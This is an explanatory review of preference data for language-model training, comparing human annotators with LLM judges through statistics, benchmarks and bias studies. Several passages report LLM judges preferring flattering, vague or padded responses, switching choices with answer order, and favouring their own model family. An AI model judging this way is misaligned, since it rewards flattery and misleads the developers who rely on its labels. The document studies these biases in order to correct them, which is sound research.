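# Combining human and language-model annotators in preference data

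## How preference data is made and how annotators are compared

Preference data records choices between answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two AI-written responses, then marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference pair, and developers collect many thousands of pairs to train language models to answer as people would like. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct text to imitate.

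An annotator is whoever supplies the label. Annotators used to be people, but language models now supply many labels because they are cheaper and faster, and some developers combine labels from both. The combination can outperform either source alone only if people and models make mistakes on different examples, so the method for measuring an annotator's mistakes matters a good deal.

### From a pair to a trained model

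Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since officeholders change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that preference, not whether the user cared about the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

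The usual way to learn from such labels is to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change it.

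Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each pair pulls on the gap between its two scores with a force equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite label. In the example, a correct label pulls with a force of 0.27 and a mistaken one with 0.73, nearly three times as hard.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps with labels from a language model.

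Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same Bradley–Terry formula and puts the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. The derivation rests on a fact about the RLHF objective: for the model that solves it exactly, a response's score equals a constant β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so that term cancels, which leaves

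d = β × [log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B))]

Here p is a response's probability under the model in training, q is its probability under a frozen copy saved before training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from that copy. With β at 0.1, a log-ratio of +4 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one gives a gap of 1, which is again a probability of 73%. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than DPO, but that DPO remains popular because it is simple. It also reports that the choice among DPO variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

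### Who supplies the labels

The first general-purpose preference datasets relied on crowd workers and volunteers, with limited quality control. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two responses to the poor labels that resulted. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from late 2023, used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. HelpSteer still used human annotators, but only those who had passed a training course and some trial assignments.

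HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2025, used domain experts as annotators. They needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. More than 6,400 people labelled about 40,000 pairs, and the rules barred them from using language models.

Preference data can also come from users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies learning from the choices people make when a chat product shows them two answers side by side. Users know why they asked the question, which a hired annotator has to guess, but nobody trains users or checks their work.

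LLM judges have spread fastest, and according to Lambert's textbook, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods are now labelled by a frontier model. Wang and colleagues object that such a dataset can be no better than its judge, and that GPT-4 favours responses resembling its own. They put GPT-4's accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs with known answers. Newer judges do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges on 1,000 RewardBench pairs, and the best was right on 95.5%.

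Careful projects collect several labels per pair. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people rated each pair on a scale from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", with grades such as "slightly better" in between. NVIDIA kept the three labels closest to one another and averaged them, but discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

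Part of that high agreement score comes from the filter. For an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2, the filtered preference labels have an agreement score of 0.878. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, kept all the annotations and got 0.389. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because their figure comes from separate helpfulness ratings rather than direct comparisons. Still, readers should check what was discarded before any agreement figure was calculated.

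### Agreement is not accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. Accuracy is the share on which an annotator's choice matches a reference label, which the experimenters treat as correct. Two annotators can agree on every pair and both be wrong. Since reference labels often come from people too, measured accuracy may be agreement with a more trusted group.

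How well an LLM judge agrees with humans depends a lot on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an LLM judge rate 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had already rated. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and at 0.04 with the crowd workers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Across models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger judges matched the experts better, but the match with the crowd workers stayed near zero.

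Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. Their ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they are a poor guide to which system writes better. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings as poorly as the judge's did. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The two panels also worked under different conditions, since the experts did a second round in which they could see one another's first scores.

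Some pairs may have no right answer. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels in two datasets and found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, excluding pairs where everyone's preference was slight. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response listed things to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a sample the researchers read by hand, length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements. Mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other.

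The Bradley–Terry formula can represent a split like this. If 60% of people prefer the long answer, it should have a small reward lead of 0.41. Taking a majority vote before training loses that information, because a 60–40 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label. In practice, though, keeping every label did not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority votes and others on the full set of labels, and both kinds gave contested pairs about as large a reward gap as uncontested ones.

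According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), human ratings vary because raters lose attention, which causes errors, but also because they interpret the task differently or must choose one answer when they find two acceptable, which are not errors. In a test of five commercial models rating toxicity, the standard method of comparing a model's ratings with a single "gold" label for each item selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

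### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Where a correct label exists, extra annotators help if their errors are independent. If three annotators are each right on 70% of pairs, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right on 78.4% of pairs. With nine such annotators, the majority would be right on 90% of pairs, and its accuracy would approach 100% as more were added.

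Systematic errors lead annotators to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 20% of pairs the worse response is longer and every annotator prefers it for its length, while on the other 80% each annotator is independently right seven times in eight. Each annotator is then right on 70% of pairs. A majority vote of three is right on 76.6%, slightly below the 78.4% it would reach if all their errors were independent, but adding more annotators can never raise the vote's accuracy above 80%.

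*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) examines how annotators' shared biases affect quality control. When an annotator prefers the longer response and two reviewers confirm the label, the label is about 93% likely to be correct if all three judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. But if the reviewers would have approved the longer response whatever its quality, the probability is still 70%. Yang and colleagues prove that a procedure that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

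Statistical correction also misses biases that annotators share. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor for each annotator, so that a careless person's labels count for less. This deals with random error, but if everyone favours longer answers, the data look exactly as they would if longer answers were better, and the reward model learns to score them higher.

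LLM judges share many errors. Kohli used nine judges from seven model families, and their majority vote was right on 92.7% of RewardBench pairs, below the best single judge. A majority vote of nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached 99.5%. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44, which Kohli converts to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, effective votes. On a separate task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine judges agreed.

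These judges date from 2024 and 2025, but better models may not help here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more correlated errors. Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between LLM judges and one such judge.

Combining people with models may make annotators' errors more independent. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) had people and image-recognition programs classify 4,800 images and estimated the correlations between their judgments. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and between two programs, but about 0.4 between a person and a program. Despite this lower correlation, pairing a person with the weakest program did not always beat pairing two people.

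### How much a combination could gain

In a fact-checking study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that a person was right on about 75% of items and an LLM judge on about 88%. On any item, both are right, only the person is right, only the LLM is right, or both are wrong. Routing means deciding, for each item, whose label to use, and a perfect router would fail only where both are wrong.

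| | Errors independent | Some hard items shared | Person wrong wherever the judge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Only the judge right | 22% | 17% | 13% |
| Only the person right | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Ceiling with perfect routing | 97% | 92% | 88% |

With independent errors, the judge is wrong and the person is right on 0.12 × 0.75 = 9% of items, and both are wrong on 0.12 × 0.25 = 3%, so combining them can give at most 97% accuracy. In the middle column, the person also gets two thirds of the judge's mistakes wrong, and the possible gain drops from nine points to four. In the last column, the person cannot correct any of the judge's mistakes. Each annotator's accuracy is the same in all three columns, so knowing both accuracies is not enough to tell which column applies.

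With independent errors, the two disagree on 31% of items. The judge is right on 22 of those 31 percentage points and the person on the other 9. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give 81.5% accuracy, well below the judge alone. To reach the ceiling, a router needs a signal that identifies the 9 points where the person is right. Each item it wrongly assigns to the person cancels one that it rightly assigns to them, so a signal that finds 6 of the 9 points but also gives the person 6 of the judge's 22 gains nothing over using the judge alone.

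Voting doesn't need a signal, but it takes more labour. If two such people and the judge were all independent, their majority vote would reach 89.3%. This is a gain of little more than one point, and it requires two human labels on every item.

The routing signal researchers most often try is the judge's own confidence, which is useful only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues list this as one of two conditions for a gain, along with errors that are at least partly independent. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that neither condition was well met. Their model was right on 68.9% of items and the majority of their human raters on 49.9%. If the errors had been independent, only the people would have been right on about 15.5% of items. The actual figure was 8.9%, so even perfect routing would have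 reached only about 78%. Their best routing rule reached 69.3%.

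## Chats, data analysis and summaries: LLM judges against users, crowd workers and experts

People can correct an LLM judge only where they notice something it misses, and what each misses depends on the task. The most detailed recent comparison is in data analysis. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a website where people upload their own data, ask a question about it and receive two complete analyses from competing AI models.

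### What users and judges reward in a data analysis

On DSArena, the user picks one model and the site supplies a second. Both models can write and run code with the same set of tools, and each writes a report, usually with charts and tables. The site shows the two analyses in random order and hides the models' names until the user votes. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Runs averaged 12 minutes, and reports averaged 13 pages and about 3,200 words.

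Sun and colleagues then gave 500 of these comparisons to three LLM judges. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same analysis as the user 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

An agreement rate of 67% is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose one analysis in each pair really is better, and users and judges make independent mistakes. They would agree on 67% of pairs if both were right 79% of the time, but also if users were right 70% of the time and judges 92%. Each comparison also has only one user's vote, so nobody knows how often two users would agree.

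The site's logs are more informative. They record nine features of each analysis, and the researchers counted how often each side chose the analysis with more of a given feature. A tool call is a step in which the model uses a tool, for example to run code or inspect the data.

| The analysis with... | Users chose it | Judges chose it (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
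| more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| more tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| the shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |

Users and judges have the same preference in every row and differ only in how strong it is. Both usually prefer the slower analysis, though users pick the faster one slightly more often. On the number of words and tables, users and judges are within three percentage points of each other, so users don't simply like everything that makes a report longer.

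The two largest gaps call for some caution, because across all 2,038 votes the analysis with more figures won only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4%, far below the rates in the sample of 500. Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference. A regression on all the votes, controlling for the two models and the other eight features, does support users' liking for figures. One standard deviation more figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, which raises an even chance to 63%. Tables and running time had similar effects, but pages had no clear effect.

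When users gave a reason for their vote, they most often called the winner "more complete" (60.9%) or "more accurate" (48.5%). The judges' written explanations focus on validation checks, consistent numbers and whether the statistics support the conclusion. In one comparison of reports on survival times, some subjects' outcomes were still unknown. The user chose the report with the stronger charts, while all three judges chose the other one. Two of them explained that it handled the unknown outcomes properly and did not treat "no significant difference" as proof that the groups were the same.

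A reader looking for the main findings could easily miss an error like that, because a false claim of equivalence looks as convincing as a true one. Sun and colleagues suggest that users often read this way, without checking the method. This is plausible, since two average reports would take nearly half an hour to read in full, but the researchers give no reading times to confirm that users hurried.

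They also looked at 37 comparisons in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Each judge chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in 15 (40.5%). This gap overstates the evidence against users because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so their choices were likely to match those decisions. With only 37 cases, the users' figure is also consistent with choosing at random.

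### How the ranking of models changes

Replacing users with judges would change the leaderboard as well as individual labels. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models on the same 500 comparisons, once from the users' votes and once from each judge's. The correlation with the users' ranking was 0.64 when the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.64 means a model typically moves about three places between the two rankings.

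Some of that movement is probably chance, because each model appears only about 80 times in the sample and several models in the middle of the table have similar ratings. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the 12 models being rated, and LLM judges can favour their own model family.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, found a much closer match between domain experts and an LLM judge. In their benchmark, models receive incomplete evidence, such as fragmented logs from a server failure, and propose hypotheses worth investigating. The experts and the judge independently evaluated 1,500 comparisons, and their rankings of the models correlated at 0.98. The two rankings put about 98% of model pairs in the same order in financial analysis, but only about 77% in biomedicine.

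Two annotators can rank models the same way but disagree on many individual pairs. If experts prefer model A's answer to model B's 70% of the time and a judge does so 60% of the time, both rank A first. But if their choices are otherwise unrelated, they agree on only 54% of the pairs. Preference data needs the individual labels, not just the order used in a leaderboard, so the 0.98 is weak evidence of how good the judge's labels would be for training. The two studies' results may differ because one used experts and the other ordinary users, or because one had three times as many comparisons.

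Sun and colleagues propose that a reward model learn usefulness and clarity from users' votes, and statistical correctness from automated checks or LLM judges. They have not tested this proposal.

### Questions with a checkable answer

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy directly when a question has a known answer. JudgeBench, a benchmark from when GPT-4o was a leading model, pairs a correct response with an incorrect one on subjects such as mathematics and code. GPT-4o picked the correct response in 59.8% of pairs, not far above guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early-2025 model that reasons through a problem before answering, reached 86.2% at its high-effort setting.

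In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM judges on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens, or several thousand words. In one task, the judges read a long piece of reasoning and decided whether its final answer was correct. They averaged 54.9% without a reference answer and 81.7% with one.

Giving the judge a reference answer mattered more than the choice of judge. GPT-5.2 scored highest without a reference answer, at 70.9%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 40.2% without one and 79.8% with one. Comparing an answer with a reference answer is much easier than working out the answer, so a human expert may add more by supplying reference answers than by labeling pairs. Stronger models than these now exist and probably need reference answers less.

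Open-ended work has no such key. Written criteria raised the judges' average accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. But at choosing which of two medical reviews offered more insight, the judges averaged 49.8% across all settings, no better than guessing. Many choices depended on the order of the two reviews. When Chen and colleagues swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times in 55.6% of pairs, so it picked a different review each time.

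Judges can also overrate responses that are detailed but have little substance. In one case, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In DSArena, the judges' evaluations seemed more careful than the human ones, but here the person saw that the response had barely addressed the question.

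### Summaries: experts, crowd workers and judges

The people in these studies differ in both expertise and task. News summaries allow a cleaner comparison because experts and crowd workers have rated the same texts under the same instructions. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses SummEval, the 1,600 summaries that Narayanan studied.

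Raters score each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether it builds from one sentence to the next), consistency (whether it contains only what the article supports), fluency (the grammar and form of individual sentences) and relevance (whether it keeps the important content).

The table gives each source's agreement with the median score of three experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value means the two sources differ systematically. The last column compares each expert with the median of the other two.

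| Criterion | Crowd workers | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | A single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

Both judges match the experts far better than the crowd workers do on coherence, consistency and relevance. The judges are open models of about 27 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

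The crowd workers' main weakness is that they do not separate the criteria. Haldar and colleagues used alpha to measure how closely a group's scores on one criterion follow its scores on another. The average was 0.45 for the crowd, 0.05 for the experts, and 0.10 and 0.06 for the two judges. If the crowd liked a summary, it tended to score it highly on everything. Someone who rates this way gives an overall impression even when asked only about accuracy.

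Factual errors are the most worrying case. In one SummEval summary, Paul Merson came on with seven minutes left in a football match. According to the article, the substitute was Andros Townsend, and Merson was a pundit who had criticised him. The experts gave the summary 1 for consistency and 3 for fluency. The sentence reads like an ordinary match report, so a rater who doesn't check the article cannot see the mistake.

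The crowd's score of −0.35 on consistency fits the idea that workers often skip that check, but doesn't prove it. Experts gave most summaries very high marks for consistency, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how generously each group used the scale.

The same problem explains much of the judges' failure on fluency. The experts' median score was a perfect 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' score on only 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, and both usually scored lower. The instructions penalise capitalisation errors and every summary in the collection is in lower case, so the judges may have deducted marks for this when the experts chose not to. Before rounding, the judges' scores still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did, with modest positive correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. Uniform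 harshness would matter less in preference pairs, where only the order counts.

Expert labels can correct much of this. Haldar and colleagues used 1,280 labelled summaries to train a simple model that predicts the experts' ratings from the probabilities each judge assigned to the five possible scores. On the other 320 summaries, agreement on fluency rose from −0.42 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.39 for Qwen 3.5. Predicting from the judges' internal activations instead gave 0.56 and 0.60, about as good as a single expert, so the judges contained information about fluency that their scores did not reflect.

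### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

DSArena's users liked figures more than the judges did, but in ordinary chats style often misleads the models rather than people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

For each test, a language model rewrote a response to add one feature, for example by padding a short answer with redundant phrases. It then rewrote the result to produce a plain version. Because both versions were rewrites, the rewriting itself was less likely to explain a preference for one of them. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

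Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report this figure for preference models in general, but it is also their average for the reward models before retraining, so it appears to exclude the LLM judges. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with people on more than half the pairs. For lists, the conflict rate was only about 15%, because people liked lists about as much as the models did.

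The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. A specific answer about exercise might explain that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one might list benefits such as "supports health". The researchers suggest that vague statements avoid criticism because they are harder to prove wrong. The judges also chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. All three judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

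The reward models' training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was only 54.4%. But on the test pairs, the presence of the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a much larger one, whether the labels come from people or language models.

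Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this with extra training pairs. Each pair kept the response that the annotator had originally preferred and added the unwanted feature to the rejected one. This reduced the average conflict from 39.4% to 32.5% and left accuracy on RewardBench essentially unchanged. The improvement came mostly from vagueness and jargon. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the correction made the reward models favor those features less than people do.

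### Why pooled labels can make a judge look as good as a person

Both the summary study and the style tests compare LLM judges with the combined verdict of several people. A combined verdict is steadier than one person's opinion, so it is easier to match. Researchers therefore give the judge an unfair advantage when they compare its score with the agreement between individual people.

Suppose each of five people is independently right on 70% of pairs. Any two of them agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. The majority of the five is right on 83.7%, so an LLM judge that is also right on 70% agrees with that majority on 0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163 = 63.5%. The judge is no more accurate than each person, but it appears better because its agreement rate is more than five points higher. A judge that is right on only 62% of pairs would agree with the majority 58% of the time and look as good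 as a person.

The remedy is to score each person the same way, against the pooled labels of the others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does this for three published tests of LLM judges in software engineering. The tests use rating scales rather than preference pairs, but the same reasoning applies. In one test, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The students' agreement with one another was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the judge, Mistral Large, reached 0.28 against their median. Comparing each student with the median of the other eight gave 0.40, which put the judge behind the students instead of ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant.

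Another problem arises when researchers look only at items on which people disagree. Selecting items this way guarantees low agreement between the raters, but the judge's scores play no part in the selection. He and colleagues tested the effect on summaries of computer code, each with three human ratings. They selected the summaries on which two of the raters disagreed, then scored the third rater as if that rater were the judge.

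On summaries of Java code, the third rater beat the human baseline by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo, scored in the same way on the same summaries, beat it by 0.26. On Python, the margins were 0.39 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's lead over the baseline on disputed items was therefore not evidence that it judged them better than a person would.

GPT-4 kept an advantage in another test, in which six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. On the half of the notes with the most disagreement, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the pooled label, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. Scoring each person against the rest raised the human figure to 0.57, and the remaining gap was not significant. But when the researchers compared GPT-4 directly with individual raters, it had a small but significant lead of 0.07.

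Across all items, the best judge in each original study scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion. Three 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges. On the programmers' notes, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64 for explaining the reason, below both GPT-4's 0.75 and the human baseline of 0.78.

The same caution applies to the relevance scores in SummEval, where both judges seem to outperform a single expert. The experts were scored against the median of two other people, which is a noisier target than the median of three used for the judges. In DSArena, the judges were scored against single votes, so they did not benefit from pooling, but their 67% can't be compared with a human score because there was no second vote on the same analyses.

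## Creative writing and cultural questions: judging taste and values

LLM judges are often poor at choosing between two competent short stories, although how poor depends on who wrote the stories and who picked the winners. A careful reader can find the mistakes in a data analysis or a news summary, but both stories may be free of mistakes, which makes the choice a matter of taste.

### Pairs with the errors taken out

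WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark from October 2025, contains 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese), from poems and scripts to speeches and advertisements. Ying, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026) wanted pairs in which neither text had an obvious flaw. They had 20 language models write five responses to each prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

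Eleven professional evaluators, each with eight hours of training, scored the remaining texts from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. In English, the preferred text typically scored 3 and the other 2, so a judge mostly has to tell an original text from a competent but predictable one.

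Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9% and seven reward models averaged 58.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always score between 47% and 53%, but Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% on the English pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1%.

The reward models lead only because of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which was right on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. The other six average about 54.5%, the same as the LLM judges. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging taste may require this, but their other results make that doubtful. A related model of the same size also reasons first and scored 56.8% in English, and reasoning made no consistent difference among the LLM judges.

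Accuracy also varied a lot by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80% of English poetry pairs but 35% of English scripts. Some of this gap is noise, since the percentages imply only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts. But on the scripts, 13 of the 14 judges picked the evaluators' favourite less than half the time, and their average was 32%, so taking a vote among them would probably not have corrected the errors.

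Two details in the published data are reasons for caution. The lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected texts, which could not happen if the texts in each pair were close in length. The English scores of two reward models are also identical in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

### Newer judges on the same texts

Chen and colleagues gave 526 of these pairs to more recent judges. As with the medical reviews, they showed each pair in both orders and counted how often each judge's choice switched.

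| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where the choice switched | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. A judge that switches its choice when the order is reversed is right once and wrong once, so it scores exactly 50% on those pairs. Any difference from 50% in its overall accuracy must come from the pairs where it kept its choice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched on most pairs but was right on about 72% of the others, so showing it every pair in both orders would be a cheap way to decide which of its labels to keep. This would help little with GPT-5.2 or Kimi-K2.6, whose stable choices were only slightly better than guessing.

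Written criteria raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but did not help the other four. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Why judges do better on Reddit stories

LLM judges have a much better record on *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Older stories have had more time to collect upvotes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer. They also required a clear gap in upvotes, and removed pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one.

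On 2,480 such pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the readers 73% of the time. Reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%. Careful selection of pairs mattered more than their number. A small model trained on far larger but less filtered sets levelled off at 65% to 70%. Having a reward model reason before choosing lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is further evidence that reasoning does not explain the 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench.

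Results on the two benchmarks most likely differ because people wrote the Reddit stories, while language models wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench, and stories by different people probably vary more. A test by Fein and colleagues supports this. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 of the prompts, then paired the stories that the best reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the higher-scored story 57% of the time and the lower-scored one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73% as a judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance on these pairs. However, 40 pairs is a small sample, and the reward model had an advantage because its scores determined the pairs.

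The judges' instructions also differed. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts, some of which asked the judge to predict which story Reddit users would upvote, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of stories. WritingPreferenceBench gave every judge the same instruction, to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance. Predicting what a familiar audience will like may be easier than judging writing well in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in 2025, so some of the stories may have been in its training data.

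The labels differ too. Upvotes combine the opinions of many readers, which makes them a steadier target than the judgments of three evaluators. WritingPreferenceBench also removed flawed texts, while LitBench did not. That difference may matter less than it seems, because in the 50 LitBench pairs the researchers read, losing stories were more often dry or confusing than ungrammatical, and winners tended to have a twist or a good joke.

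People can supply reasons as well as labels. A judge guessing between two options is right half the time, so training that rewards correct choices also rewards bad reasons. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had a critique written by a person. A second model learned from those critiques which points a good comparison should cover, then graded the judge's explanations on all the pairs. If an explanation gets three points right, omits one and misstates one, its grade is (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 1 + 2 × 1) = 0.67, so a misstatement lowers the grade more than an omission. Judges trained this way did better on seven benchmarks, including LitBench, than judges trained on the labels alone.

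### Self-preference and preference leakage

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compares human and machine writing. It uses 100 stories from Reddit and another 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and one open-source LLM judge scored the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The table gives average scores out of 5 for five of these qualities.

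| Quality | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People found the two sets of stories largely indistinguishable. They gave the AI stories significantly higher scores only for authenticity and elaboration (the amount of detail). The judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities.

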